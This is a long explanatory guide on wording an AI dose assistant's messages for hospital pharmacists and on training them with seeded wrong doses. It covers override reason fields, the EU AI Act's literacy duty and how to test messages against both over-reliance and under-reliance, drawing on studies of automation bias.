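This wording is also an untested illustration. It gives each side's reason, avoids saying the pharmacist has "overridden" anything, and leaves out job titles and track records. Naming the assistant may do little harm. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it was labeled as coming from AI, but the label didn't change their accuracy or how much they relied on the advice.

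If the prescriber can't be reached and the patient can't wait, the message should name the next person to call. Asking the assistant again would not provide an independent opinion.

### Adapting explanations to the operator's trust

Another approach is to adapt the message to how much the operator trusts the tool. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, ran experiments in which people answered a question, saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. Participants then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

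Doctors' trust in an AI affected both how often they accepted its wrong diagnoses and how often they rejected its right ones. On written cases, doctors with high trust accepted 26% of the wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of the right diagnoses, compared with 40% when trust was higher.

The researchers then used the ratings to choose what people saw next. When trust was below 5, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, it added a reason why the answer might be wrong. In a test with science questions and the language model LLaMA 3.1, two groups of 30 people produced these results:

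| | Same advice for everyone | Advice adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These error rates cover only questions where the person and the AI initially disagreed. The sum of the two rates when trust was low or high also fell, from 83.5% to 68.2%, so the method did more than replace one kind of error with the other.

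In the experiment with doctors, showing a supporting explanation every time made decisions less accurate overall. On science questions, a ten-second pause when trust was high reduced over-reliance. Showing a ten-second message that the AI was thinking when trust was low did not help, and the message was false because the AI was doing no extra reasoning.

The method would be hard to use in a pharmacy. Participants had to rate their trust after every question, and they learned the right answer each time, whereas pharmacists seldom learn it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's earlier interactions instead, but none of their five methods reliably identified low or high trust. A hospital that misjudged a pharmacist's trust could reassure someone who already trusted the assistant too much.

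An ethical objection is also that the software steers people by choosing which facts they see. Two pharmacists with the same order could see opposite arguments because one had a bad experience with the assistant yesterday. Neither would know what the other saw. A company could also use the same method to raise acceptance of its product.

One reply is that a fixed message also influences people, and that pointing out a true reason for doubt can help them think. Srinivasan and Thomason reject using trust estimates to manipulate people, and they encourage developers to disclose that the AI is modeling trust. Disclosure helps, but a pharmacist who knows about the method still can't assess a reason the software has left out.

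A fairer version would let every pharmacist open both the reason for the dose and the reason for doubt, and would change only which appears first. The hospital should tell pharmacists about this and keep their trust ratings from their managers. Even then, it would be better to start by adapting the message to the type of order. The hospital has measured the assistant's accuracy on children's orders, and high trust may be reasonable on orders where the assistant is much more accurate than the pharmacist.

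### Wording the reason field

Many systems ask for a reason when someone overrides a recommendation. The answer could help the next person who handles the order and help the makers improve the tool, but people often enter whatever will close the prompt.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* shows that a reason field can collect very little useful information. Staff at two Saudi hospitals gave no reason for 37.7% of overridden alerts and chose "physician approved override" for another 43.3%. They typed a reason for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those entries were meaningless characters, such as "CCCC".

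Requiring operators to give a reason for an override doesn't ensure that they give a useful one. At six US Veterans Affairs medical centers, prescribers had to respond when they overrode the most serious drug-interaction alerts, but 53% of the responses were "no reason provided". According to *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug-drug interaction alerts* (2007), only 20% of the reasons were useful to the pharmacists who checked the orders.

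The override reasons that operators can choose from are often poor. Wright, McEvoy and Aaron (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found 177 reasons on the lists at ten US sites, though three categories accounted for 78% of overrides. Many of the reasons were promises of later action, such as monitoring the patient, and some were deferrals to a colleague who might never see the entry. Poly and colleagues list "will adjust the dose as recommended" among the common reasons for overriding dose alerts, although someone who chooses it is agreeing with the alert.

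Some apparent disagreements are only delays. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which appeared 1,243 times. Clinicians overrode it 742 times, but in 650 of those cases they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Another 182 responses came from a separate "Remind me next visit" button. Without an option to postpone, those responses would probably have been recorded as disagreements too.

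The question should be about the patient and should not make pharmacists defend themselves. "Why are you ignoring this recommendation?" implies that the override is misconduct, and pharmacists may accept a wrong dose to avoid answering. A better question is "What is the main reason for your dose?" The options below are based on five types of override that Singh and colleagues distinguish. The wording is an example and has not been tested.

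| Option | What the tool's makers might do |
|---|---|
| "I have information that is not in the chart" | Add that information to the assistant's inputs |
| "I read the same information differently" | Have specialists review the recommendation |
| "A hospital rule or instruction applies" | Add the rule to the assistant |
| "I would like a colleague to check" | Offer support, and leave the recommendation unchanged |
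| "I cannot answer now" | Leave the case out of the training data |

None of the options should be preselected, and none should apply to nearly every order, as "physician approved override" does. Choosing the first option should open a field for the new fact, so that the answer can change the dose. The last option lets a busy pharmacist move on without giving a false reason. Without it, they would probably click the first item on the list.

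The screen should also say who will read the answer, for example: "The prescriber and the pharmacy team can see this. We do not use it to assess staff." The hospital can include the second sentence only if it is true.

If the system asks for a reason only after an override, even a well-worded field makes overriding slower than accepting, and a pharmacist with forty orders has an incentive to accept doubtful doses. The hospital can keep the field optional for routine orders, or also ask for a reason after a small random sample of acceptances. Neither solution has direct evidence behind it, so the hospital should check whether over-reliance rises after it adds the field.

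### What overrides can and cannot teach the makers

Overrides are a good source of evidence about faults in the software. *Cranky comments* reports that reviewing the comments users left when they overrode alerts revealed malfunctions in 26% of one system's active rules. It suggests that hospitals with few resources could start by searching the comments for words that irritated people use.

A comment may reveal that an alert's content is correct but its timing is wrong. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to verify a new patient's home medications. It appeared when physicians opened the list before pharmacists had finished their part. Rewording the reminder would not have fixed the timing. Larger hospitals may have too many comments to read, and *Why do users override alerts?* explores using a language model to summarize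 them.

Overrides are much weaker evidence about which recommendation was right. If the makers trained the assistant to copy the pharmacists in the 78 disagreements on standard adult orders, it would learn 18 corrections and 60 mistakes.

Singh and colleagues call one version of this problem "suppression bias". In their hypothetical example, 35 of 50 primary care clinicians reject a recommended heart drug because they have never started a patient on it. A system that counted votes would stop recommending the drug, even though the clinicians needed help using it. Singh and colleagues propose estimating each clinician's skill in the relevant area and giving more weight to the responses of more skilled clinicians. They have not yet validated this method, and they warn that it could amplify a mistaken habit that experts share.

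Once a tool stops making a recommendation, operators can't override it, so the makers get no sign if suppressing it was a mistake. Override rates would fall, and the tool would appear to have improved. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend occasionally presenting suppressed recommendations in validation cases and checking them against guidelines.

Acceptances can also mislead the assistant's makers, because someone who accepts 95% of recommendations without reading them provides almost no evidence that the advice is good. An edited dose is more informative than a plain rejection because it shows what the pharmacist preferred and how far the suggestion was from it. The record should keep the assistant's original dose even if the suggestion later changes. Otherwise, if the assistant changed its dose to match the pharmacist's, they would seem to have agreed from the start.

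To learn which dose was right, the makers need evidence beyond the exchange between the assistant and the pharmacist. Patient outcomes can help, but pharmacists may override more often for the sickest patients, who would do worse on either dose. For the invented hospital, a simpler check is to have senior pharmacists review a random sample of both overrides and acceptances. They would see the full chart and the two doses, without knowing which came from the assistant.

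## Writing the training script

A pharmacist who releases a slightly wrong dose may never find out. In a training session, the trainer knows the right doses, so trainees can accept a wrong one, learn about it a minute later and try again without putting a patient at risk. An on-screen warning that the assistant makes mistakes can't give them that experience.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared warning people that an automated aid could fail with both warning them and letting them experience failures. The researchers had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and later excluded one for not following the procedure. The aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. All the students were warned that it could fail and told to cross-check it. During an hour of training,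 the aid worked perfectly for half of them. For the other half, it missed two of the ten faults, and the students got feedback on which faults they had found.

In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed two faults and ended with one wrong diagnosis:

| | Warning only | Warning and two missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute when there was no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
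| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

By the second missed fault, the students who had received only the warning did almost as well as the others, probably because they had learned the same lesson from the first missed fault. In a pharmacy, learning from a missed error could mean that a patient gets an overdose.

The training had no effect on wrong diagnoses. In an earlier study that Bahner and colleagues summarize, by contrast, trainees who had encountered wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't watch the system more closely when the aid gave no warning. Practice with the dose assistant should therefore include both wrong doses and missing warnings.

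Trainees also need practice in interpreting what they find. About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the information that would have shown it was wrong. A trainer could ask pharmacists to say, before they open the chart, which result would make them reject the dose, though none of these studies tested that.

The experiment was small, and students were tested on the same day as the training, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. The results also leave out how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so they are evidence only about over-reliance. A review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Even the students whose training included missed faults overlooked some in the test, so a hospital should use training in addition to its other safeguards.

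### The order of a session

A session of about 90 minutes could have five parts:

1. The assistant's purpose, and who decides.
2. Where it does well and badly.
3. Practice orders, with the right answer after each.
4. Practice in disagreeing.
5. What will happen when the assistant changes.

The evidence for the first part is indirect. In a simulation described in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians stopped unsafe AI recommendations more often than safe ones, but not all of the unsafe ones. A colleague's comments led a minority of physicians to follow an unsafe recommendation. The researchers suspect that a short briefing on the tool's benefits, its limits and the legal position could have prevented this, but they didn't test it.

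For the second part, the best evidence comes from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues on fake reviews, satellite images and birds. Each person classified 30 items, and those who had an AI's help learned that it was 90% accurate. But it was right on 95% of the ordinary items and on only 40% and 20% of those in two difficult groups. Beside each difficult item, some people saw a sentence giving the AI's accuracy on that type of item.

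The sentence helped most with two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answer did worse on these birds than people with no AI, but people who also saw the sentence did not. Once they knew the AI confused the two species, they could tell them apart themselves. With fake reviews, learning that the AI did badly on very short ones did not improve people's accuracy on those reviews. Cabrera and colleagues think people didn't know what to do instead.

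On both tasks, people who saw the descriptions were more accurate overall than people without AI, partly because they followed the AI on ordinary items. They were not significantly more accurate overall than people who saw only the AI's answers, and on satellite images the groups did not differ. Each group had only about 25 people. The descriptions appeared beside the items rather than in a briefing beforehand, so a trainer should repeat them during the practice orders.

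Cabrera and colleagues advise keeping such descriptions few, simple and actionable. For example, "For a child, work out the dose yourself before you look at the assistant's" is better than "The assistant is less accurate for children" because it gives pharmacists a step they are able to carry out.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* argues that people learn how far to rely on an AI through exposure rather than explanation, which would favor spending most of the session on the third part. But the 272-person study behind that argument did not compare the two, because every participant got feedback after each judgment.

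### Practice in disagreeing

People are more willing to use an imperfect tool if they can change its output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, had 288 people forecast students' scores on a math test. Participants learned that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and most then chose whether to use it. Of those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. The second group's forecasts were more accurate as a result.

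A second study with 816 people found that the size of the permitted change hardly mattered. Of those who couldn't adjust the model, 47% chose to use it, compared with 71% of those who could adjust it by 10 percentiles and 68% of those who could adjust it by only 2.

This is encouraging for reducing under-reliance, but the researchers measured how much people used the model, not whether they changed the right forecasts. The model also forecast better than the participants, so greater use of it usually helped. Letting a pharmacist adjust a dose only slightly would be dangerous, because they may need to halve it or stop it altogether. Trainees should practice making the whole correction, including entering a new test result, holding the order and calling the prescriber.

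Trainees should also practice under pressure from a colleague. The trainer can play a nurse who wants the dose released because the assistant recommended it and the patient is waiting. A review of AI in sepsis care, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, similarly recommends simulations with deliberately wrong advice and a pause when the advice conflicts with the patient's condition. These recommendations do not come from a trial.

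### Only successes or only failures

A session in which the assistant is always right can teach trainees to accept everything. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

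| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every radiologist had the same perfect start, so the study can't show how much of the damage that start caused. A perfect start is still a poor model for a training session, and vendors' demonstrations often resemble it.

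Showing failures carries the opposite risk. In the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion by Dietvorst and colleagues, described earlier, some participants had something close to a practice session, in which they saw their own answer, the model's and the right one after each forecast. Across the five studies, 83% of these participants saw the model do better, but the practice still made them less likely to choose it.

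In the first study, people with no experience of the model rated their confidence in it at an average of 3.04 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.49 among those who had seen its forecasts. Seeing human forecasts significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one of the four studies that tested this. Support for the model fell even in a forecasting task where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

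The effect may be weaker in a pharmacy, because most of the assistant's doses are right. Those participants saw the model err almost every time, since a forecast of a student's exact rank is rarely exactly right. But the trainer should still expect the first wrong dose to make a strong impression. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, also found that an aid's failures had stronger effects than experience of it working reliably.

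A trainer who scores only the errors that trainees catch could encourage them to reject good advice too. In an art task described in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading advice cut accuracy from 51% to 34%. The people who did best against misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was right (a correlation of −0.42). The link was weaker among dermatology professionals, and it doesn't show that resisting bad advice causes people to waste good advice. Still, a trainer needs to measure whether trainees accept correct doses as well as whether they catch wrong ones.

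### Choosing the mix

A random sample of real orders would contain too few errors to practice on. The assistant is wrong on 3% of standard adult orders, so a sample of 20 would have a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of including no errors. The trainer has to add wrong doses on purpose, and then keep trainees from thinking that they are as common in real orders.

One way to choose is to start with the types of failure, not a percentage. Suppose the hospital picks four that are either frequent or very harmful. Each appears twice, so that trainees can get it wrong once and try again. Each also has two look-alikes in which the assistant is right:

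| What to check | Assistant wrong | Look-alike where it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney test | A newer result shows reduced function | A newer result is still normal |
| Child's weight | The child has gained 4 kg since the recorded weight | Today's weight matches the recorded one |
| Earlier blood thinner | The patient had one in the ambulance | The patient had none |
| No warning | The ordered dose is too high | The ordered dose is safe |

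Eight ordinary orders with correct doses bring the total to 24, of which 8 have wrong doses and 16 have correct ones. Without the look-alikes, trainees could score well by rejecting every order with an old kidney test, and never learn to look for the newer one. The trainer should shuffle the orders and include a wrong dose among the first few, to avoid the perfect start that the radiologists had.

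This mix is a judgment call, because Bahner and colleagues got their result with two failures in ten and didn't compare other proportions. If trainees reject many correct doses, the trainer can add more ordinary orders.

The trainer should tell each trainee how many of the 8 wrong doses they accepted and how many of the 16 right doses they rejected. A single score would hide overreliance, since someone who accepted every dose would still get 16 out of 24.

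Trainees also need to know that the assistant errs more often in the session than at work. If they left believing that a third of its doses were wrong, they would have good reason to query every one. But with the harm values used earlier, querying 1,000 standard adult orders would cause 970 units of harm in needless calls, while releasing them after the usual checks would cause 600. The trainer can mention the higher error rate at the start, but should give the exact number of errors only afterward, because trainees who know there are eight may start counting.

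### When the assistant changes

An update can make pharmacists' experience with the tool out of date. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* lowered the quality of an AI's advice partway through a task, and people's performance fell sharply and then only partly recovered. Cabrera and colleagues suggest sending out new descriptions of an AI's behavior with each update, though they didn't test this.

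"We have upgraded the assistant to make it even more accurate" would encourage pharmacists to accept more doses of every kind. A more useful notice might read as follows. The figures are invented and nobody has tested the wording:

> "The assistant changes on Monday. In our tests, the new version was right on 279 of 300 orders for adults with reduced kidney function, up from 255. Keep confirming these doses with the prescriber. On six orders from the emergency department, the new version read a weight in pounds as kilograms, a mistake the old one did not make. Check the weight unit on orders from that department. The training page has three practice orders."

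The first paragraph reports an improvement but keeps the instruction the same, because an error rate of 7% is still above the 4.8% threshold for a query. The practice orders are there because, in the spacecraft experiment, experience of one kind of failure did not protect people from another. If an update doesn't change what pharmacists should do, a line in the version history is probably enough.

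### What EU law requires

Article 4 of the EU AI Act used to require organizations to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, which includes the skills needed to make informed decisions about AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced that article in July 2026. Organizations that supply or use AI systems must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who use the systems on their behalf. They don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. According to the regulation's preamble, the earlier, stricter duty did not suit every organization and was a burden on smaller ones.

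The measures Article 4 requires have to take account of people's knowledge, experience and training, the setting, and the people affected by the system. The hospital therefore has reason to write different script lines for new and experienced pharmacists and to cover children's orders separately. Article 4 doesn't prescribe a course, a test or practice with errors, so a hospital could probably comply with much less than the session described here.

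However, the European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers* warns that asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient". That guidance was for the old wording, and the new article requires the Commission to publish practical examples. The Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy* page, which also predates the change, says that national market surveillance authorities enforce the duty.

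Anyone copying terms from the AI Act into a script should know that the Act uses "operator" for companies such as suppliers, importers and the organizations that use a system (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). In that sense, the hospital is an operator and the pharmacist is a member of its staff.

### A script for the pharmacy

The trainer's lines below are illustrations, and nobody has tested their wording.

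| Part of the session | What the trainer says |
|---|---|
| Purpose | "The assistant suggests a dose and you decide whether to release it. It can't see the patient, and it can't see results from other hospitals." |
| Strengths and weaknesses | "On standard adult orders, it was right on 582 of 600 and we were right on 540. On children's orders, it was right on 63 of 100 and we were right on 82. For a child, work out the dose yourself first, then confirm it with the prescriber. If an adult has reduced kidney function, confirm the dose too." |
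| Before the practice orders | "I have put in more wrong doses than you will meet at work, so that you can practice finding them. After each order, I will show you the right dose and where the answer was." |
| After the first wrong dose | "It used the test from 3 March, and there is one from this morning. Look for a newer test on the next order too. If there isn't one, this mistake is no reason to reject the dose." |
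| After the last order | "Eight of those 24 doses were wrong. In our tests, it was about one in ten overall, and three in a hundred on standard adult orders." |
| Disagreeing | "I'm the nurse, the patient is waiting, and the assistant says 500 mg. You think that's too much. What do you do?" |
| Updates | "When the assistant changes, we will tell you what it now gets right and wrong, and what to do differently." |

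New and experienced staff need some different lines in the script. According to *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of AI for finding collapsed lungs, both the benefit of a correct alert and the harm of a wrong one may be greatest for junior physicians. In the mammogram study, wrong suggestions misled experienced readers less, but even the most experienced got fewer than half of those cases right. Experienced staff may also fail to use good advice. In the experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, people who considered themselves experts were much less likely than others to switch to a better option when the AI always gave advice.

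For new staff, the trainer could add:

> "You don't have to prove the assistant wrong before you call. 'I can't confirm this dose' is a good enough reason. If its dose surprises you, find out why before you accept it or change it."

For experienced staff:

> "You will catch mistakes that the assistant can't. But on standard adult orders it was right more often than we were, so when you want to change one of those doses, look for a fact that supports your doubt. If you can't find one and still doubt the dose, call."

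Two shorter scripts are common, and each pushes pharmacists toward one error. "Trust the tool" leads them to release all the assistant's doses, including the 37% of children's doses that are wrong. "Always verify" doesn't specify what to check or when to stop. If pharmacists took it to mean calling about every dose, they would do more harm than by querying only the children's and kidney orders, as the earlier calculation showed. With forty orders to finish before morning, they would more likely check the doses that looked odd and release the rest, which could include wrong doses that look ordinary.

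## Testing the wording against both errors

Nobody has tested the messages written for the invented hospital, and some of them could make pharmacists' decisions worse. Asking pharmacists which version they prefer wouldn't show whether they do. In the experiment with logic questions and jars of beans, Bo and colleagues found that people rated the advice as less helpful with all three altered versions, including the disclaimer, the only version that helped them tell right advice from wrong. The hospital has to count how often pharmacists accept wrong doses and how often they reject right ones, with both the new wording and its current wording.

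### The procedure

A test could have seven steps:

1. Check that pharmacists understand the new message.
2. Randomly assign each pharmacist to the current wording or the new one.
3. Ask for the pharmacist's own dose before showing the assistant's.
4. Show a mix of right doses and seeded errors, the same for both groups.
5. Give pharmacists a reason to avoid both errors.
6. Report the two error rates separately.
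7. If the new wording passes, try it on real orders.

The comprehension check could follow the one in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices with AI advice. After a tutorial, they had two attempts at a few questions about the task and the advice, and the researchers excluded 12 others who failed twice. The hospital could ask pharmacists what "582 of 600" counts, for example. It shouldn't exclude those who get this wrong, because they will be using the assistant anyway. If many of them misread the message, the writer should fix the wording before going on.

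The test should compare the new wording with the current wording rather than a blank screen, because the hospital is deciding whether to replace the current wording. Each pharmacist should see only one version, because someone who learned from the new message to look for a newer kidney test might keep doing so under the old one. The participants should be pharmacists because most earlier experiments tested novices, including 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

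The assistant's real mistakes from the silent run are the best source of seeded errors, because invented ones may be easier or harder to spot. For each error, the team should write down what evidence would reveal it. They can then record whether pharmacists opened that evidence, understood it and corrected the dose.

These are separate hurdles, as *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found when people oversaw AI agents whose work contained seeded defects. One defect was in the refund logic. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should have come to zero. In 35 instances, participants' extra checks produced evidence that could have revealed a defect, but in five of those they didn't recognize what it meant. In another five instances, they checked a plausible but unrelated risk. Participants resolved 27.8% of the defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second,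 an improvement that came from choosing better checks rather than running more. Pharmacists may improve similarly during a test, so the team should shuffle the orders and look at the early ones separately.

Bo and colleagues paid participants $1.28, plus up to 26 cents for correct answers given before and after seeing the advice. They note that this may have encouraged people to hedge by giving two different answers. Paying for only one of the two, picked at random, would remove the incentive to hedge. The bonus also has to count both accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice, because a bonus only for catching wrong doses would encourage pharmacists to query every dose.

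Paying participants for accuracy does not make a test equivalent to work on a hospital ward. In one experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, wrong advice cut accuracy by about 18 percentage points, and payment for accuracy did not significantly change that drop.

### Asking for a first answer changes reliance

A pharmacist who releases a wrong dose may have followed the assistant or made the same mistake independently. The team can tell which happened only if the pharmacist enters a dose before seeing the assistant's advice, but entering a dose first also changes how people treat the advice.

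*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) compared radiologists who saw an AI's findings at the start with others who first recorded a provisional decision. Those who decided first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their own design, in which everyone answered first, was a form of cognitive forcing.

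In the hospital, the assistant's dose appears immediately on standard adult orders. A test that always asked for the pharmacist's dose first would probably make over-reliance on those orders look rarer than it is, and under-reliance look more common. The team can deal with this by running the test in two blocks, a first in which the assistant's dose appears immediately and a second in which pharmacists enter their own dose before they see the assistant's.

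The first block can't show why any one pharmacist released a wrong dose. But random assignment should make the two groups about equally good at the task, so a clear difference in how many wrong doses they release would suggest that the wording caused it. The second block can then help explain the difference.

### Relative reliance and self-reliance

Bo and colleagues use two rates, both limited to cases where the advice differs from the person's first answer. Relative reliance on correct advice, or RLR, is the share of right advice that people follow. Relative self-reliance, or RSR, is the share of wrong advice that they reject:

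RLR = right advice followed ÷ (right advice followed + right advice rejected)

RSR = wrong advice rejected ÷ (wrong advice rejected + wrong advice followed)

The under-reliance rate is therefore 1 − RLR and the over-reliance rate is 1 − RSR. Dividing RLR by 1 − RSR gives a ratio that compares how often people follow right advice with how often they follow wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means that they follow both equally often. On the logic questions, the results were:

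| Version | RLR | RSR | RLR ÷ (1 − RSR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice (control) | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.66 ÷ 0.56 = 1.18 |
| Disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.71 ÷ 0.44 = 1.61 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.52 ÷ 0.38 = 1.37 |

The ratio is a useful summary but a poor target. If pharmacists followed 4% of right advice and 1% of wrong advice, the ratio would be high, at 4, even though they ignored 96% of the right advice. The team should always report both rates alongside the ratio.

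Researchers define these measures differently. Suppose the assistant suggests a wrong dose, and the pharmacist rejects it but keeps a different wrong dose. Bo and colleagues count that as good self-reliance. According to Raees and Papangelis, the original definition of RSR leaves this case out because it covers only people whose first answer was right. An older approach uses only the final decision, so if a pharmacist independently made the same mistake as the assistant, it would count that as over-reliance. The hospital can use any of these definitions, but it should choose one before the test and use the same one in any retest.

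### Reweighting by how often the advice is right

Bo and colleagues showed right and wrong advice equally often. Real tools are usually right more often than that, so the team should reweight the two rates. If p is the share of disagreements in which the advice is right, then:

share of good decisions = p × RLR + (1 − p) × RSR

With the rates from the logic questions, this gives:

| Version | Advice right in 50% of disagreements | Advice right in 90% |
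|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Disclaimer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 0.57 | 0.53 |

When the advice is right in 50% of disagreements, highlighting works slightly better than plain advice. The two are equal at about 56%. Above that, people shown highlighting lose more by rejecting right advice than they gain by avoiding wrong advice, and at 90% highlighting is clearly worse.

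The figure for p has to come from disagreements. The hospital's assistant is right on 90% of all orders, but in the earlier count of 220 disagreements with pharmacists it was right in only 55%. It was right in 77% of the disagreements over standard adult orders and 33% of those over children's orders. If pharmacists behaved like the people in the experiment, highlighting would lower the share of good decisions on standard adult orders from 0.61 to 0.54 and raise it on children's orders from 0.51 to 0.59. A team that used 90% for every order would miss the possible benefit of highlighting for children's orders.

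This calculation assumes that people behave the same way however often the advice is right. That is unlikely to be exactly true, since people who use a good tool for months probably learn to accept more of its advice. Seeding fewer errors makes a test more realistic, but the team then needs more orders to measure over-reliance.

The rates are also uncertain. The drop in following right advice under highlighting had a p-value of 0.1, so even highlighting's poor result at 90% could be due to chance, and the gap of 0.02 at 50% is too small to mean anything. The score treats both errors as equally harmful. It also measures how well people decide whether to follow the advice, not whether their final answers are correct, and someone who rejects wrong advice may still keep a wrong answer of their own.

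### How an average can hide a worse message

Overall accuracy can stay flat while people get much worse at catching errors. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks that included spotting unsafe plans and deceptive answers by AI systems. The results below combine three people's votes on each item.

In one version, people saw up to three possible answers from the language model Sonnet, each with a short reason:

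| | Without help | With Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Correct where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |

Overall accuracy barely moved because gains where Sonnet was right nearly offset losses where it was wrong. People did 7.3 percentage points better on the 65.3% of items that Sonnet got right, which added about 4.8 points to overall accuracy, while losses on the other items subtracted about 5.6. In another version, the model Gemini divided each task into smaller ones and suggested answers to most of them. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy where Gemini was wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, a loss that a team measuring only overall accuracy would have missed.

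Shi and colleagues can't show that participants were randomly assigned to these versions, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the drop. Two data-handling faults also nearly led them to wrong conclusions. On one task, older records gave the unaided group about seven votes per question, compared with about three for the other groups, which made unaided people look more accurate. On another task, the researchers' software discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because of how people had typed them, but only 0.08% of the answers in the version with smaller tasks. Both faults were easy to fix once the researchers checked each group separately. The hospital should also check each group separately for missing and unreadable entries.

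An average can also rise merely because people accept more of everything. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right about 75% of the cars. Some people saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw what it had concluded from the photographs and from the technical details, with explanations:

| | Verdict only | Verdict, parts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
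| Rejected wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The extra detail raised the score by five points, but only because people accepted more advice and the advice was usually right. They got no better at telling which advice was wrong. They also seemed to reject wrong advice less often, though that difference could be chance in this comparison. When the researchers looked only at the separate verdicts for photographs and details, those verdicts did significantly reduce how often people rejected wrong advice.

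The same results look much worse with the hospital's harm values, under which releasing a wrong dose is 20 times as bad as a needless query. For every 100 decisions, people using the fuller display rejected right advice about seven fewer times and accepted wrong advice about two more times. If a needless query counts as one unit of harm, that change would prevent about 7 units in the pharmacy and cause about 40.

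### How many judgments the test needs

Suppose the hospital wants to detect a drop in acceptance of wrong doses from 56% to 44%, the difference that Bo and colleagues found between plain advice and the disclaimer. Researchers commonly aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a two-sided significance level of 5%. The number of judgments needed in each group is then roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

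Here p₁ is 0.56 and p₂ is 0.44, so n = 7.84 × 0.4928 ÷ 0.0144, or about 270 judgments in each group, all of which must be of wrong doses. The hospital would need about 1,080 in each group to detect a drop half as large, from 56% to 50%.

The formula also assumes that every judgment is independent, as if each came from a different pharmacist. But a careful pharmacist tends to be careful on every order, so eight judgments from one person provide less information than eight from different people. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of judgments per person and ρ measures how similar one person's judgments are. If each pharmacist judges 8 wrong doses and ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.7. The hospital then needs about 460 judgments from 58 pharmacists in each group, instead of 270 from 34.

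Nobody knows ρ before the first test, and it could be small. In the used-car experiment, accuracy hardly varied between people after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but it varied a great deal between cars. That suggests using many different orders, because results from a test that gives everyone the same eight seeded errors might not hold for other errors.

### A limit on lost acceptance and a rule for release

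Some wording will reduce acceptance of wrong doses by making pharmacists suspicious of every dose. The hospital therefore needs a limit on how far acceptance of right doses may fall, which it can set using its harm values.

In 1,000 standard adult orders, the assistant is right 970 times and wrong 30 times. If the new wording lowers acceptance of wrong doses by 12 percentage points, pharmacists release 3.6 fewer wrong doses, which prevents 72 units of harm. Each point of lost acceptance of right doses adds 9.7 needless queries, or 9.7 units of harm. A loss of about 7.4 points would cancel the benefit, so a limit of 5 points would leave a reasonable margin.

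The hospital should require the whole 95% confidence interval for the loss to lie on the safe side of the limit. Finding no significant loss isn't enough, because a small test can easily miss a large loss. The 14-point loss with highlighting, for example, was not significant.

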